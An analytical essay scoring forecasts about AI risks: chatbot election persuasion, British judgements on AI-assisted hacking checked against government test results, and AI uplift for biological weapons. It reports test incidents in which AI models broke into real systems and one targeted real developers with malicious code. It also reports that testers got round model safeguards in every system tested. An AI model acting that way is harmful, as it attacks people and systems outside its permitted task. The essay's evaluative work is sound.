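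Official warnings had focused on foreign governments, but most of the known AI content in 2026 came from American campaigns that bought airtime openly. Foreign operations also continued. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) says that in October OpenAI reported stopping an Iranian attempt to place almost 100 fabricated news stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world, under the names of seven invented reporters. Some of the outlets published them. Sources in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) said that federal cooperation with states and industry had weakened before the midterms, so the public may have been less likely to hear about foreign fakes than in 2024. The absence of a known foreign deepfake scandal is therefore less reassuring than it would have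 been then.

### Persuasion by conversation

AI could change votes through chatbots that argue with people, as well as through fake recordings. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AI systems were more persuasive than ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters, even though the human experts could choose their issues, research them in advance and earn £1,000 bonuses.

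The AI's main advantage was supplying a lot of information quickly. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising real donations for Save the Children, so its influence extended beyond survey answers.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested hidden manipulation, which is what many people fear most, on 3,160 participants. A chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21.

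The small effect of AI in 2024 is a poor guide to this kind of persuasion. That year's fakes competed for a few seconds of attention and mostly reached people who already agreed with them, whereas participants in Hackenburg's experiments had a whole conversation. It is difficult for a campaign to get voters to do that outside a study. Xinhua cites a survey in which one in five American voters planned to use AI to look into a race on their ballot, and about two in five had already received election information from an AI search summary. Consultants have begun advising candidates on how to influence what chatbots tell such voters.

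The effect of chatbot persuasion on an election would depend heavily on how many voters it reached. By a rough calculation, if 1% of voters had an openly persuasive conversation, all favouring the same side, and their votes shifted as much as opinions did in the experiment, the overall vote would shift by about 0.2 percentage points. Trying covertly to persuade 20% of voters for eight weeks would also produce a shift of about 0.2 points. Either could decide a very close race but not a typical one. Both figures are probably too high, because most people hold their party loyalties more firmly than their views on a single economic policy, and the other side would have chatbots too. However, if a fifth of voters had the open conversation, the same calculation would give a shift of about four points, more than the margin in many competitive elections.

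## British forecasts of AI-assisted hacking, 2023–2027

British officials began writing about AI-assisted hacking in 2023. They usually gave probabilities, in the terms of the probability yardstick, so their forecasts are easier to score than warnings of a cyber Pearl Harbor, which seldom included one. Three documents cover the period to 2027. The UK government published its assessment of generative AI to 2025 in October 2023. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, followed with *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* in January 2024 and *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* in May 2025.

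The table lists eight of their judgements for which there was at least some evidence of the outcome by December 2026. The squared gaps use the midpoint of each range. Open models are those that anyone can download and run.

| Published | Judgement | Range | Deadline | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | AI "unlikely to fully automate computer hacking" | 25–35% | 2025 | No known case | 0.09 |
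| October 2023 | Open models "highly unlikely" to be more capable than the leading commercial ones | 10–20% | 2025 | They were not | 0.02 |
| January 2024 | AI will "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of attacks | 95–100% | January 2026 | Probably true, but unmeasured | 0.00 if true |
| January 2024 | "More advanced uses" of AI in hacking "unlikely to be realised" | 25–35% | End of 2024 | No known case | 0.09 |
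| January 2024 | More sophisticated uses "highly likely to be restricted" to groups with expertise, resources and good training data | 80–90% | January 2026 | Disputable | 0.02 or 0.72 |
| May 2025 | Fully automated advanced attacks "unlikely" | 25–35% | 2027 | Arguably achieved in tests, no known real attack | 0.49 if tests count, otherwise open |
| May 2025 | Most significant advance "highly likely" to be AI-assisted discovery and exploitation of software flaws | 80–90% | 2027 | Right so far | 0.02 if it stays right |
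| May 2025 | "Technical surprise is likely" | 55–75% | 2027 | Happened | 0.12 |

The squared gaps between forecasts and outcomes average about 0.06 if a scorer decides every doubtful case in the forecasters' favour and no fully automated attack happens before the last deadline. They average about 0.25, no better than saying 50% every time, if the scorer instead counts a campaign that was 80–90% automated as fully automated hacking, treats the use of a commercial AI model as a breach of the "restricted" judgement, and accepts a test on a simulated network as an advanced attack. The result therefore depends much more on how the scorer reads the wording than on whether the forecasters should have said 20% or 40%.

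The deadlines are also ambiguous. "To 2027" could mean the start or the end of that year, so in early December 2026 the judgement about fully automated attacks had either less than four weeks left or more than a year.

### What AI models could do in tests

The best evidence of AI's hacking ability comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that has tested AI models since November 2023. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models of late 2023 succeeded less than 9% of the time on hacking tasks suited to an apprentice with under a year's experience. By 2025 the best models succeeded half the time, and one had completed some tasks that usually require more than ten years' experience.

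Realistic multi-stage attacks were still too hard for the models. On a simulated network with nine hidden markers, one for each stage of an attack, models increasingly completed the first stage but seldom the second or third. AISI's findings cover models released up to October 2025, so they support the 2023 forecast about full automation even if its deadline was the end of 2025.

AISI also measures the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete alone. Its researchers estimate how long each task would take a human expert, and have timed experts on over a third of the tasks. They calculate the task length at which a model succeeds a given share of the time. For example, they estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. To keep the results comparable, they limit each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small units of text that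 a model reads and writes, so the results understate what the newer models can do.

The length of cyber tasks that AI can complete has been doubling every few months. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time from eight months to 4.7. A separate study by the research firm Lyptus Research, described in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, found a similar acceleration. AISI also compared its results with software engineering data from METR, a research non-profit.

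| Estimate | Tasks | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Hacking | From 2023 | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | Hacking | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus Research | Hacking | Since 2019 | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus Research | Hacking | Since 2024 | 5.7 months |
| METR data, analysed by AISI | Software engineering | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months |

A forecaster who assumes that task length doubles every eight months would predict eightfold growth over two years, while one who assumes it doubles every 4.7 months would predict about 34-fold growth.

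Two models released in the spring of 2026 then exceeded both of AISI's trends: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which was announced on 7 April. Mythos completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, so AISI could no longer use the task set to find the model's limits.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* also reports a test on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, which AISI estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. No earlier model had finished it, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. Mythos failed on a second network, which simulates industrial equipment. A newer version of the model later solved that network in three of ten attempts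 and The Last Ones in six of ten.

The Last Ones was an easy target in some respects. It had deliberately planted weaknesses, no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and Mythos started with access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" company systems, but it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

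Bruce Schneier thought that early claims risked overstating the immediate threat from Mythos, according to The Record's *UK warns businesses to address cyber risks amid Anthropic AI panic*. He noted that similar warnings had accompanied earlier generations of AI tools, but still saw the steady spread of hacking capabilities as a reason for organisations to reassess their defences. Ciaran Martin, an Oxford professor and the NCSC's first head, compared Mythos to a striker who is brilliant against teams with no goalkeeper but untested against a good one.

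By December AISI had a harder test, a simulated network called Zero Energy with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke in without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. This partly answers the goalkeeper objection, though a simulation has no business to disrupt and no owner to call the police. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so ordinary users might not get the same results. But safeguards are only a partial barrier, since by late 2025 AISI had found ways around them in every system it had tested.

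The NCSC responded with a blog post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reported that the NCSC was urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments. According to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*, the NCSC considered any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date, which would include its own assessment of May 2025.

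### Accidents during testing

Alexander Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real computer systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. Anthropic disclosed four such cases and explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

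AISI also had an accident that August, when Claude Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model, targeted real software developers during a test. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that one developer rejected the malicious code the model had submitted, and that AISI found no resulting harm. AISI then searched around 40,000 records of past tests for similar behaviour.

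Nobody meant to attack these systems, so the accidents are not evidence of how often criminals or states use AI. They are evidence of capability, because the systems were real and no human was choosing each step. But reusing an exposed password is not an "advanced" attack, so the accidents are weaker evidence against the NCSC's judgement about automation than the Zero Energy test, even though that test was only a simulation.

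### Real attacks

An espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 is the closest a real attacker is known to have come to automated hacking. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, the attackers used Claude to break complex attacks into smaller tasks and automated 80–90% of their operations. Anthropic believed they were a Chinese state-sponsored group.

The campaign doesn't refute the 2023 judgement, which used the word "fully", because people still did 10–20% of the work. It is stronger evidence against the 2024 judgement that sophisticated uses would be restricted to groups with expertise, resources and good training data. The state-sponsored group presumably had expertise and resources, but it didn't need training data because it used a commercial model that Anthropic had already trained. The NCSC had written that training AI on good data would "remain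 crucial" for its effective use in hacking to 2025. It had also seen a "realistic possibility" that such requirements would matter less over time, and this was the better forecast.

Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reports that the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in the year to August 2026, gave support in 337 cases and rated 80 as nationally significant. Most successful attacks still relied on familiar methods. At large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four ways: attackers exploited internet-facing software, sent phishing messages, misused valid accounts or exploited remote-access services. This fits the NCSC's 2024 forecast that the threat through 2025 would come from improvements to existing techniques.

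Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* reports that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, linked hostile states to three-quarters of the past year's attacks on critical infrastructure. The figures do not show how many of those attacks involved AI.

The Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI could transform cyber operations within months. Three months later, in September 2026, Alexander Martin wrote that software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. Schneier's caution about the immediate threat had therefore held up for at least five months, although the tests had since produced more alarming results.

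The lack of a known fully automated attack is only moderate evidence that none has happened, because attackers don't usually announce their methods and investigators may be unable to tell whether a command came from a person or a model. The Record also mentions leaked Chinese documents that describe efforts to build AI systems that can move through defended networks undetected. The documents are evidence of an intent to build such systems, but they aren't evidence that anyone has succeeded.

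### Safe claims about direction

The NCSC's most prominent forecast in January 2024 was that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. If the forecast is true, its squared gap is 0.0006, the smallest in the table. It is probably true, since AI makes phishing messages easier to write and attackers were already using AI. But nobody can confirm it, because nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without AI.

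The NCSC proposed a rough test, writing that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would indicate that attackers were using AI effectively. But attacks can increase for many other reasons, such as a war or a new criminal business model. The NCSC's annual reviews recorded 89 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2024, 204 the following year and 80 the year after that. AI models improved rapidly throughout those three years, so the count cannot be a good measure of AI's effect.

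Before the forecast's two years were up, NCSC (2024) stated in its annual review that criminals were using AI to increase the volume and impact of attacks. The agency was thus reporting that its own forecast had come true.

A forecast is informative if it improves on what its readers already believed. Suppose that in January 2024 a typical reader put a 90% chance on AI making cyberattacks more numerous. The squared gap between that estimate and the outcome would be 0.01, so the NCSC's near-certainty could reduce it by 0.01 at most. Suppose the same reader put a 50% chance on open models overtaking commercial ones by 2025. The government called this "highly unlikely", and AISI found in 2025 that open models trailed the best commercial ones by six to ten months. The government's judgement was correct on a question that could easily have gone the other way, and it would have cut the reader's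 squared gap from 0.25 to 0.02.

Safe claims can also make a bad forecast harder to notice by improving the average score. An agency that makes one "unlikely" judgement and gets it wrong has a score of 0.49. If it adds nine near-certain claims that nobody would dispute, its score falls to 0.05, although its readers have learned nothing more.

The NCSC makes many such claims. Four of the eight key judgements in its 2024 assessment contain "almost certainly", as do five of the six in its 2025 assessment. One of the 2025 judgements is that insufficient security will almost certainly give capable attackers more opportunity to misuse AI, which is nearly true by definition. The 2023 document similarly forecast that developers would "almost certainly" release larger and better language models.

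Presenting the 2025 assessment, the minister Pat McFadden repeated the forecast least likely to be wrong, that AI was "going to increase not only the frequency but the intensity of cyberattacks", as Tech Monitor reported. The judgement about fully automated attacks would have been more useful to organisations deciding what to prepare for, but it appeared several pages into the text and not among the key judgements.

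In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC called AI "highly likely" to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors. Oddly, this is a step lower on the yardstick than the "almost certainly" it used in 2024, when there was much less evidence. The two claims are not identical, and it is unclear whether the NCSC changed the term deliberately.

Some confident judgements were informative. In 2024 the NCSC expected AI to help mainly with social engineering, or tricking people into handing over passwords or clicking on links. In 2025 it judged instead that the most significant development would "highly likely" be AI that helps to find and exploit software flaws. The question had several plausible answers, and the 2025 judgement looks right so far.

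A security company called AISLE found all 12 of the flaws fixed in a January 2026 release of the encryption software OpenSSL. Some of the flaws dated from 1998. Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source software that programmers had already tested extensively with automated tools. The people who found these flaws wanted to fix them, but attackers can search in the same way.

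### Limits that aged badly

These documents' predictions about what AI would not do held up less well than their predictions that it would do more. This is unsurprising, because progress in AI tends to support the second kind of prediction and weaken the first.

The limit that proved least accurate is in the NCSC's 2025 assessment, which called fully automated advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027" and added that "skilled cyber actors will need to remain in the loop." The word "unlikely" left roughly a 30% chance of such attacks, but the statement about skilled actors was unqualified. Within a year Mythos had completed The Last Ones without a human in the loop, and within 19 months two models had done the same on a much harder network. A careful reader could take the second statement as an explanation of the first, but someone planning a company's defences would more likely have remembered the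 unqualified one.

The NCSC can still defend the forecast. It covered "end-to-end" attacks, and in The Last Ones the model started with access to the network. Nobody is known to have carried out a real end-to-end attack. However, the forecast referred to "the development of" these attacks, which sounds more like a capability than a crime. On that reading, a government test against a well-secured network is good evidence that the capability has been developed.

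The 2024 assessment also included a table of how much the NCSC expected AI to help three kinds of attacker at each stage of an attack over two years. It expected AI to help least with "lateral movement", in which an intruder spreads from one computer to others on the same network. For this stage, it forecast "minimal uplift" for states and organised criminals and "no uplift" for unskilled attackers.

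Those two years ended in January 2026, and less than three months later a model took over a whole simulated network by itself. The table may have been right about actual criminals up to then, since there is little evidence that unskilled ones were using AI in this way. But a company that used it to decide which defences to postpone would have had very little warning. The table cannot be scored because the NCSC ranked its levels of uplift without defining them.

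The predicted limits with shorter deadlines were more accurate. AISI found that no model could complete an expert-level hacking task before April 2025. That supports the NCSC's judgement that more advanced uses were unlikely before 2025, although a state could have had more capable AI in secret. The judgement about open models also held until its deadline. If open models continue to trail by six to ten months, they would match the Mythos of April 2026 between October 2026 and February 2027. AISI warns that the earlier lag may not predict how quickly they will catch up with that model.

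### The assumption of no breakthrough

In its 2024 assessment, the NCSC assumed there would be "no significant breakthrough in transformative AI" in the next two years. It defined transformative AI as an advanced system with a transformative impact on society, and gave human-level general AI as an example. It said readers should keep the assumption under review, because a breakthrough could have significant implications for malware and the discovery of unknown software flaws.

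This assumption, which the NCSC stated openly, made every judgement in the assessment conditional on there being no breakthrough. But the NCSC did not estimate how likely a breakthrough was, so readers could not work out the overall probabilities they needed. Suppose a breakthrough had a 20% chance of happening, and advanced uses of AI had an 80% chance of appearing with one and a 30% chance without. The overall chance would then be 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 40%. On the yardstick, 40% is a "realistic possibility", while 30% is "unlikely".

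It is also unclear whether the assumption failed. In late 2024 developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and AISI dates the faster doubling of hacking ability from then. These models had not transformed society by January 2026, so there had been no breakthrough as the NCSC defined it. Yet they produced the kind of acceleration the assumption was meant to exclude. If the NCSC's forecasts for those two years had failed badly, its defenders and critics could have disagreed about whether a breakthrough was to blame.

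The NCSC dropped the assumption in 2025 and wrote that "technical surprise is likely". This was an improvement, because it gave readers a probability and told them which way to be cautious. The surprise came the following spring, when Mythos and GPT-5.5 exceeded AISI's trends. But the NCSC did not explain how the likelihood of a surprise affected its other judgements, and readers might have prepared differently if it had. For example, if it put the chance of a surprise at 65%, and the chance of fully automated attacks without one at only 5%, its overall estimate of 30% implied a chance of about 43% with one.

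### Was "unlikely" a fair number?

In October 2023, a 30% probability of fully automated hacking by 2025 was, if anything, too high. The best models failed more than nine in ten apprentice-level tasks, and the deadline was between 14 and 26 months away. A forecast of "highly unlikely" would have reduced the squared gap between forecast and outcome from 0.09 to 0.02. The government had a sensible reason not to go lower, as it noted that progress since 2020 had "greatly outpaced expert expectations".

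AISI's measurements allow a rough check of the May 2025 judgement. In mid-2025 the best models could complete hacking tasks that take a human a little over an hour about half the time. The Last Ones takes a human 20 hours, or 4.3 doublings from one hour. If task length doubled every eight months, models would reach 20 hours in about mid-2028, after even the later reading of the deadline. If it doubled every 4.7 months, they would reach 20 hours in early 2027. Mythos first completed The Last Ones in April 2026, before either date.

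This calculation is crude. Mythos succeeded in three of ten attempts rather than half, and used up to 100 million tokens per attempt rather than 2.5 million. A long attack on a weak network may also be easier than a single difficult puzzle of the same length. Still, the calculation suggests that 30% was defensible for someone who expected progress to continue at the slower rate, but too low for someone who had noticed it speeding up. AISI published both estimates after the NCSC's assessment, although the NCSC may have seen some of the data early.

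The three "unlikely" judgements in the table are also consistent with good calibration as a group. If each event had a 30% chance, about one of the three would happen on average (3 × 0.3 = 0.9), and either none or one has happened, depending on whether tests count. But three forecasts are far too few to establish much. If each event instead had a 60% chance, and the events were independent, there would be a 35% chance that no more than one would happen.

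A better criticism is that officials used the same word for very different periods. The 2024 forecast about "more advanced uses" covered 11 months, while the 2025 forecast about fully automated attacks may have covered 32. An event with a 30% chance of happening in 11 months has about a 65% chance of happening in 32 months if the monthly risk stays the same. Fully automated attacks were harder to achieve, which could justify a lower monthly risk, but by 2025 the technology was also much better and was improving faster. Nothing in the 2025 assessment shows that officials weighed these factors against each other.

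Officials also left the 30% figure unchanged for a long time. The NCSC published its next full assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, in November 2026, 18 months after the previous one. If task length was doubling every 4.7 months, it grew about 14-fold in between. AISI was reporting new results every few months, so officials could have publicly revised the figure at regular intervals.

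### The forecasts for 2028

The NCSC's newer forecasts are bolder. In its November 2026 annual review, the agency judged it "highly likely" that attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure by 2028. Unlike most of the earlier judgements, this is a forecast of an attack, with a method, a type of target, a deadline and a probability. The main gap is the meaning of "AI-powered", which could cover any malware written with an AI model's help, making the forecast fairly safe, or only malware that uses a model to make decisions during the attack.

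Journalists changed the NCSC's probability as soon as they reported it. One of the titles on Constantin's article weakened it to "likely". ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) had "will" in the headline and "likely" in the summary below. If there has been no such attack by the deadline, the squared gap between forecast and outcome will be 0.72 for the NCSC's forecast, 0.42 for Constantin's title and 1 for the ABC headline.

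## Warnings about AI and biological weapons, 2023–2026

British officials gave probabilities for AI-assisted hacking, but governments have rarely given one for an AI-assisted biological attack. The most useful figures come from surveys of experts and skilled forecasters outside government. Those forecasters expected AI to match expert virologists on a test years later than it did, and they greatly overestimated how much it would help beginners in a laboratory.

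### What governments have said

The UK government's October 2023 assessment of generative AI contains one relevant judgement with both a deadline and a probability: that, to 2025, dependence on physical supply chains would "almost certainly remain an impediment" to using generative AI for sophisticated physical attacks. This was more a reassurance than a warning, and it seems to have been right, which gives it a squared gap of about 0.0006. But it was a very safe claim, because even a successful attack would not have refuted it if the attackers had struggled to buy equipment.

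The passage on weapons in the same document does not include a probability. Officials wrote that generative AI could help violent groups and individuals "assemble knowledge" for attacks, including chemical, biological and radiological ones. They expected other barriers to persist, such as obtaining components and learning practical skills, but added that these had been falling and that AI "could accelerate this trend".

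They did see a "realistic possibility", meaning 40–50%, that AI would speed up the development of some related technologies, such as biotechnology, by 2025. If any speeding up counts, this almost certainly happened, and the squared gap is 0.30. On that reading, the forecast was so easy to fulfil that they should have given it a much higher probability.

American officials were no more specific. In a 2024 report on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, the Department of Homeland Security warned that AI could make such attacks easier for people at every level of skill. It did not say how likely this was or when it might happen. The International AI Safety Reports, which independent experts write at the request of governments, concentrate on what AI models can do. The 2026 edition noted that several developers had added safeguards to new models because their tests could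 not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. This uncertainty is a good reason for precautions, but it is compatible with almost any probability that the models would provide such help.

Ken McCallum, the head of the British security service MI5, has made the most prominent recent statements. In October 2025 he said that would-be terrorists were already trying to use AI for "weapons research", but warned against "hype and scaremongering", according to ABC 17 News. A year later he said the greatest concern about the misuse of AI was terrorists developing biological weapons, according to Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026).

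McCallum added that this had not yet happened. CNN's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026) reports the conditional warning that "comparatively low sophistication actors" may become more capable if governments fail to put effective guardrails around AI. The condition resembles "unless the world acts" in *World at Risk*, though McCallum did not say that an attack was likely.

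| Date | Officials | Claim | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | UK government | Supply chains will hinder sophisticated physical attacks | 2025 | "Almost certainly" |
| October 2023 | UK government | AI could speed up the fall of other barriers | None | "Could" |
| 2024 | Homeland Security | AI could make attacks easier | None | None |
| October 2026 | MI5 | Less sophisticated attackers may gain ability | None | "May", without guardrails |

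McCallum did use a term from the probability yardstick in the 2026 speech, when he said that a terrorist attack of some kind was "highly likely", which means a probability of 80–90%. But he didn't state the period this covered or give a probability for the attack he feared most.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's survey

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people who had done very well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Of the experts, 78% had a doctorate, and 59% knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Both groups gave numerical estimates of the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and then of how that chance would change if AI reached various levels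 of ability by early 2026.

The median expert put the risk at 0.3% for the year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The superforecasters gave similar answers. According to the study's abstract, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030.

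AI had already reached the first threshold. After the survey, the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio gave the test to the teams of virologists and found that OpenAI's o3 model matched the best team as of April 2025. The forecast was therefore more than five years too late. The institute thought AI had probably also passed a second threshold, on long written questions about biological threats.

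The two risk estimates show that the experts thought AI was unlikely to pass the test. A forecaster who put the overall risk at 0.3% and the risk if AI passes at 1.5% could consistently give it at most a 20% chance of passing (0.2 × 1.5% = 0.3%). The medians come from different people and may not fit together exactly, but they are in line with the late date that most participants gave.

Since the condition has been met, the experts' estimate of 0.3% a year was too low by their own reasoning. The risk may still not be 1.5% a year, because they may also have misjudged how much the test result mattered. They may have assumed that an AI able to pass the test could also do much else, and would arrive in a world that had changed in other ways by the 2030s.

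Some evidence for this comes from a second survey, which the institute began several months after o3 matched the virologists. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports that the median of 77 forecasters for 2028 was again 0.3%. The second panel had different members, and its question was slightly broader because it also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Still, if forecasters had generally accepted the first panel's conditional estimate, the second panel's median should have been closer to 1.5%.

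Despite the agreement on 0.3%, individual forecasts varied widely. In the second survey, a quarter of the forecasters gave 0.005% or less and another quarter gave 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. Parry and colleagues also explain that "human-caused" included laboratory accidents, so 0.3% is not the chance of a biological attack alone.

The order of the first panel's estimates is also somewhat odd. The median risk was 1.5% if AI matched virologists on a test, but only 1.25% if it enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, which sounds considerably more dangerous. The gap is small and may be noise, but is a reason not to treat either number as precise.

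### What quiet years can show

The capability forecast was shown to be wrong within months, because anyone with access to the model and the test could check it. The epidemic forecast covers 2028, and even then the outcome will probably provide very little evidence about whether it was right.

Three years passed between the British assessment of October 2023 and McCallum's 2026 speech without any known epidemic of this kind. If the risk was 0.3% a year, the chance of three years without one was 0.997³, or 99.1%. If it was 1.5%, the chance was 0.985³, or 95.6%. The outcome was very likely under either forecast, so it barely helps to choose between them.

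The table shows how slowly the evidence builds up. The last column is for someone who begins by finding the two rates equally plausible.

| Years without an epidemic | Chance at 0.3% a year | Chance at 1.5% a year | Remaining belief in the 1.5% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.1% | 95.6% | 49% |
| 10 | 97.0% | 86.0% | 47% |
| 50 | 86.1% | 47.0% | 35% |
| 100 | 74.0% | 22.1% | 23% |

A single epidemic would be much more informative, since it is five times as likely at the higher rate and would raise that person's belief in the higher rate from 50% to 83%. A few quiet years don't give much support to sceptics, or to officials who want to show that safeguards are working. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant, which is doubtful when AI is improving quickly, so even a century of quiet years before 2023 would be weak evidence about the risk from a model released in 2026.

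The British yardstick describes annual risks of 0.3% and 1.5% alike as a "remote chance" (0–5%), so an official warning could keep the same wording while the risk grew fivefold. Over ten years, the chance of at least one epidemic is about 3% at the lower rate and 14% at the higher, and the second would be "highly unlikely" instead of "remote". The difference between the rates is large for a government deciding what to spend. At more than 100,000 deaths per epidemic, 0.3% means over 300 expected deaths a year and 1.5% means over 1,500.

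### Measuring uplift

Since attacks are too rare to count, researchers have tried to measure uplift, the extra ability that AI gives someone who already has the internet. In an early experiment on attack planning, RAND (2024) found no statistically significant difference in viability between plans made with AI and plans made without it. RAND concluded that the models of the time could not help with such planning, but did not measure how far short they fell. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) linked much of the political interest in the subject to a burst of media coverage, often featuring the heads of think tanks and AI companies.

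Later written and computer-based tests found large effects. AISI reported in December 2025 that the best models scored up to 60% higher than its baseline for experts with PhDs on open-ended biology questions. In one AISI study, non-experts wrote instructions for a laboratory procedure involving viruses, and those using AI had 4.7 times the odds of producing feasible instructions.

Odds 4.7 times as high mean the AI group's success rate was less than 4.7 times the internet group's. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 34% of the AI group would have.

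*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet on a range of biology problems. The novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The study had only 57 participants, ten of whom did all the written and multiple-choice tests, so its averages depend on few people.

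Developers have also run their own trials. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic found notable uplift in tasks related to acquiring biological weapons in tests of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4, which contributed to its decision to put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. Zhang and colleagues add that earlier uplift studies often had only eight to ten participants. Developers also have some reason both to be cautious about their own models and to want to sell them, so it would be useful for outsiders to repeat these trials.

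The largest public laboratory trial gave a very different result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. The participants worked without human guidance for eight weeks on tasks that together resemble making a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

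So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The uncertainty range runs from AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. Other results suggested a modest benefit. People with AI did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, though the uncertainty range again included no effect.

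One of the trial's designers, writing for METR (2026), explains that it was meant to find out whether high test scores translate into practical help. By then o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The high scores of mid-2025 models mostly did not translate into practical help. The models often gave wrong answers on one of the harder tasks, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

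The result surprised the second panel of forecasters, who had predicted it in advance.

| Median forecast of core-task completion | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The virologists knew the most about the work but made the worst forecasts, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. There were only 17 virologists, however. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the epidemic risk, nine raised it and 30 did not change it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

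The two panels erred in opposite directions. The first seems to have underestimated how quickly AI would learn to answer difficult test questions, and the second seems to have overestimated how much those answers would help someone doing laboratory work.

### Do materials and skill still limit attackers?

Many people who doubt the warnings argue that information was never the main obstacle. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skills that are hard to learn from text. The trial supports the point about skill, since more than nine in ten participants failed even with AI. It did not test whether they could obtain materials or equipment, because the researchers supplied both. Real attackers would have to obtain them without attracting attention. The tasks also stopped well short of making a weapon.

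Even so, five beginners finished the core tasks with only the internet for help, so lack of skill does not always prevent success. Most participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. Attackers might also have more than eight weeks.

AI's contribution to the risk can be large even if other barriers remain. Suppose 1,000 people attempt a project, 10% of them can plan it, and 5% of those planners can do the laboratory work. Five succeed. If AI raises the share who can plan it to 34%, and the new planners are just as good in the laboratory, 17 succeed. The overall risk more than triples even though the laboratory work is no easier. But if only 1% of the new planners can do the laboratory work, the total is about seven. The argument about skill is therefore strongest if the people AI helps to plan are also the most likely to fail later. The trial gives some support to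 this view, but it used models that are now well over a year old.

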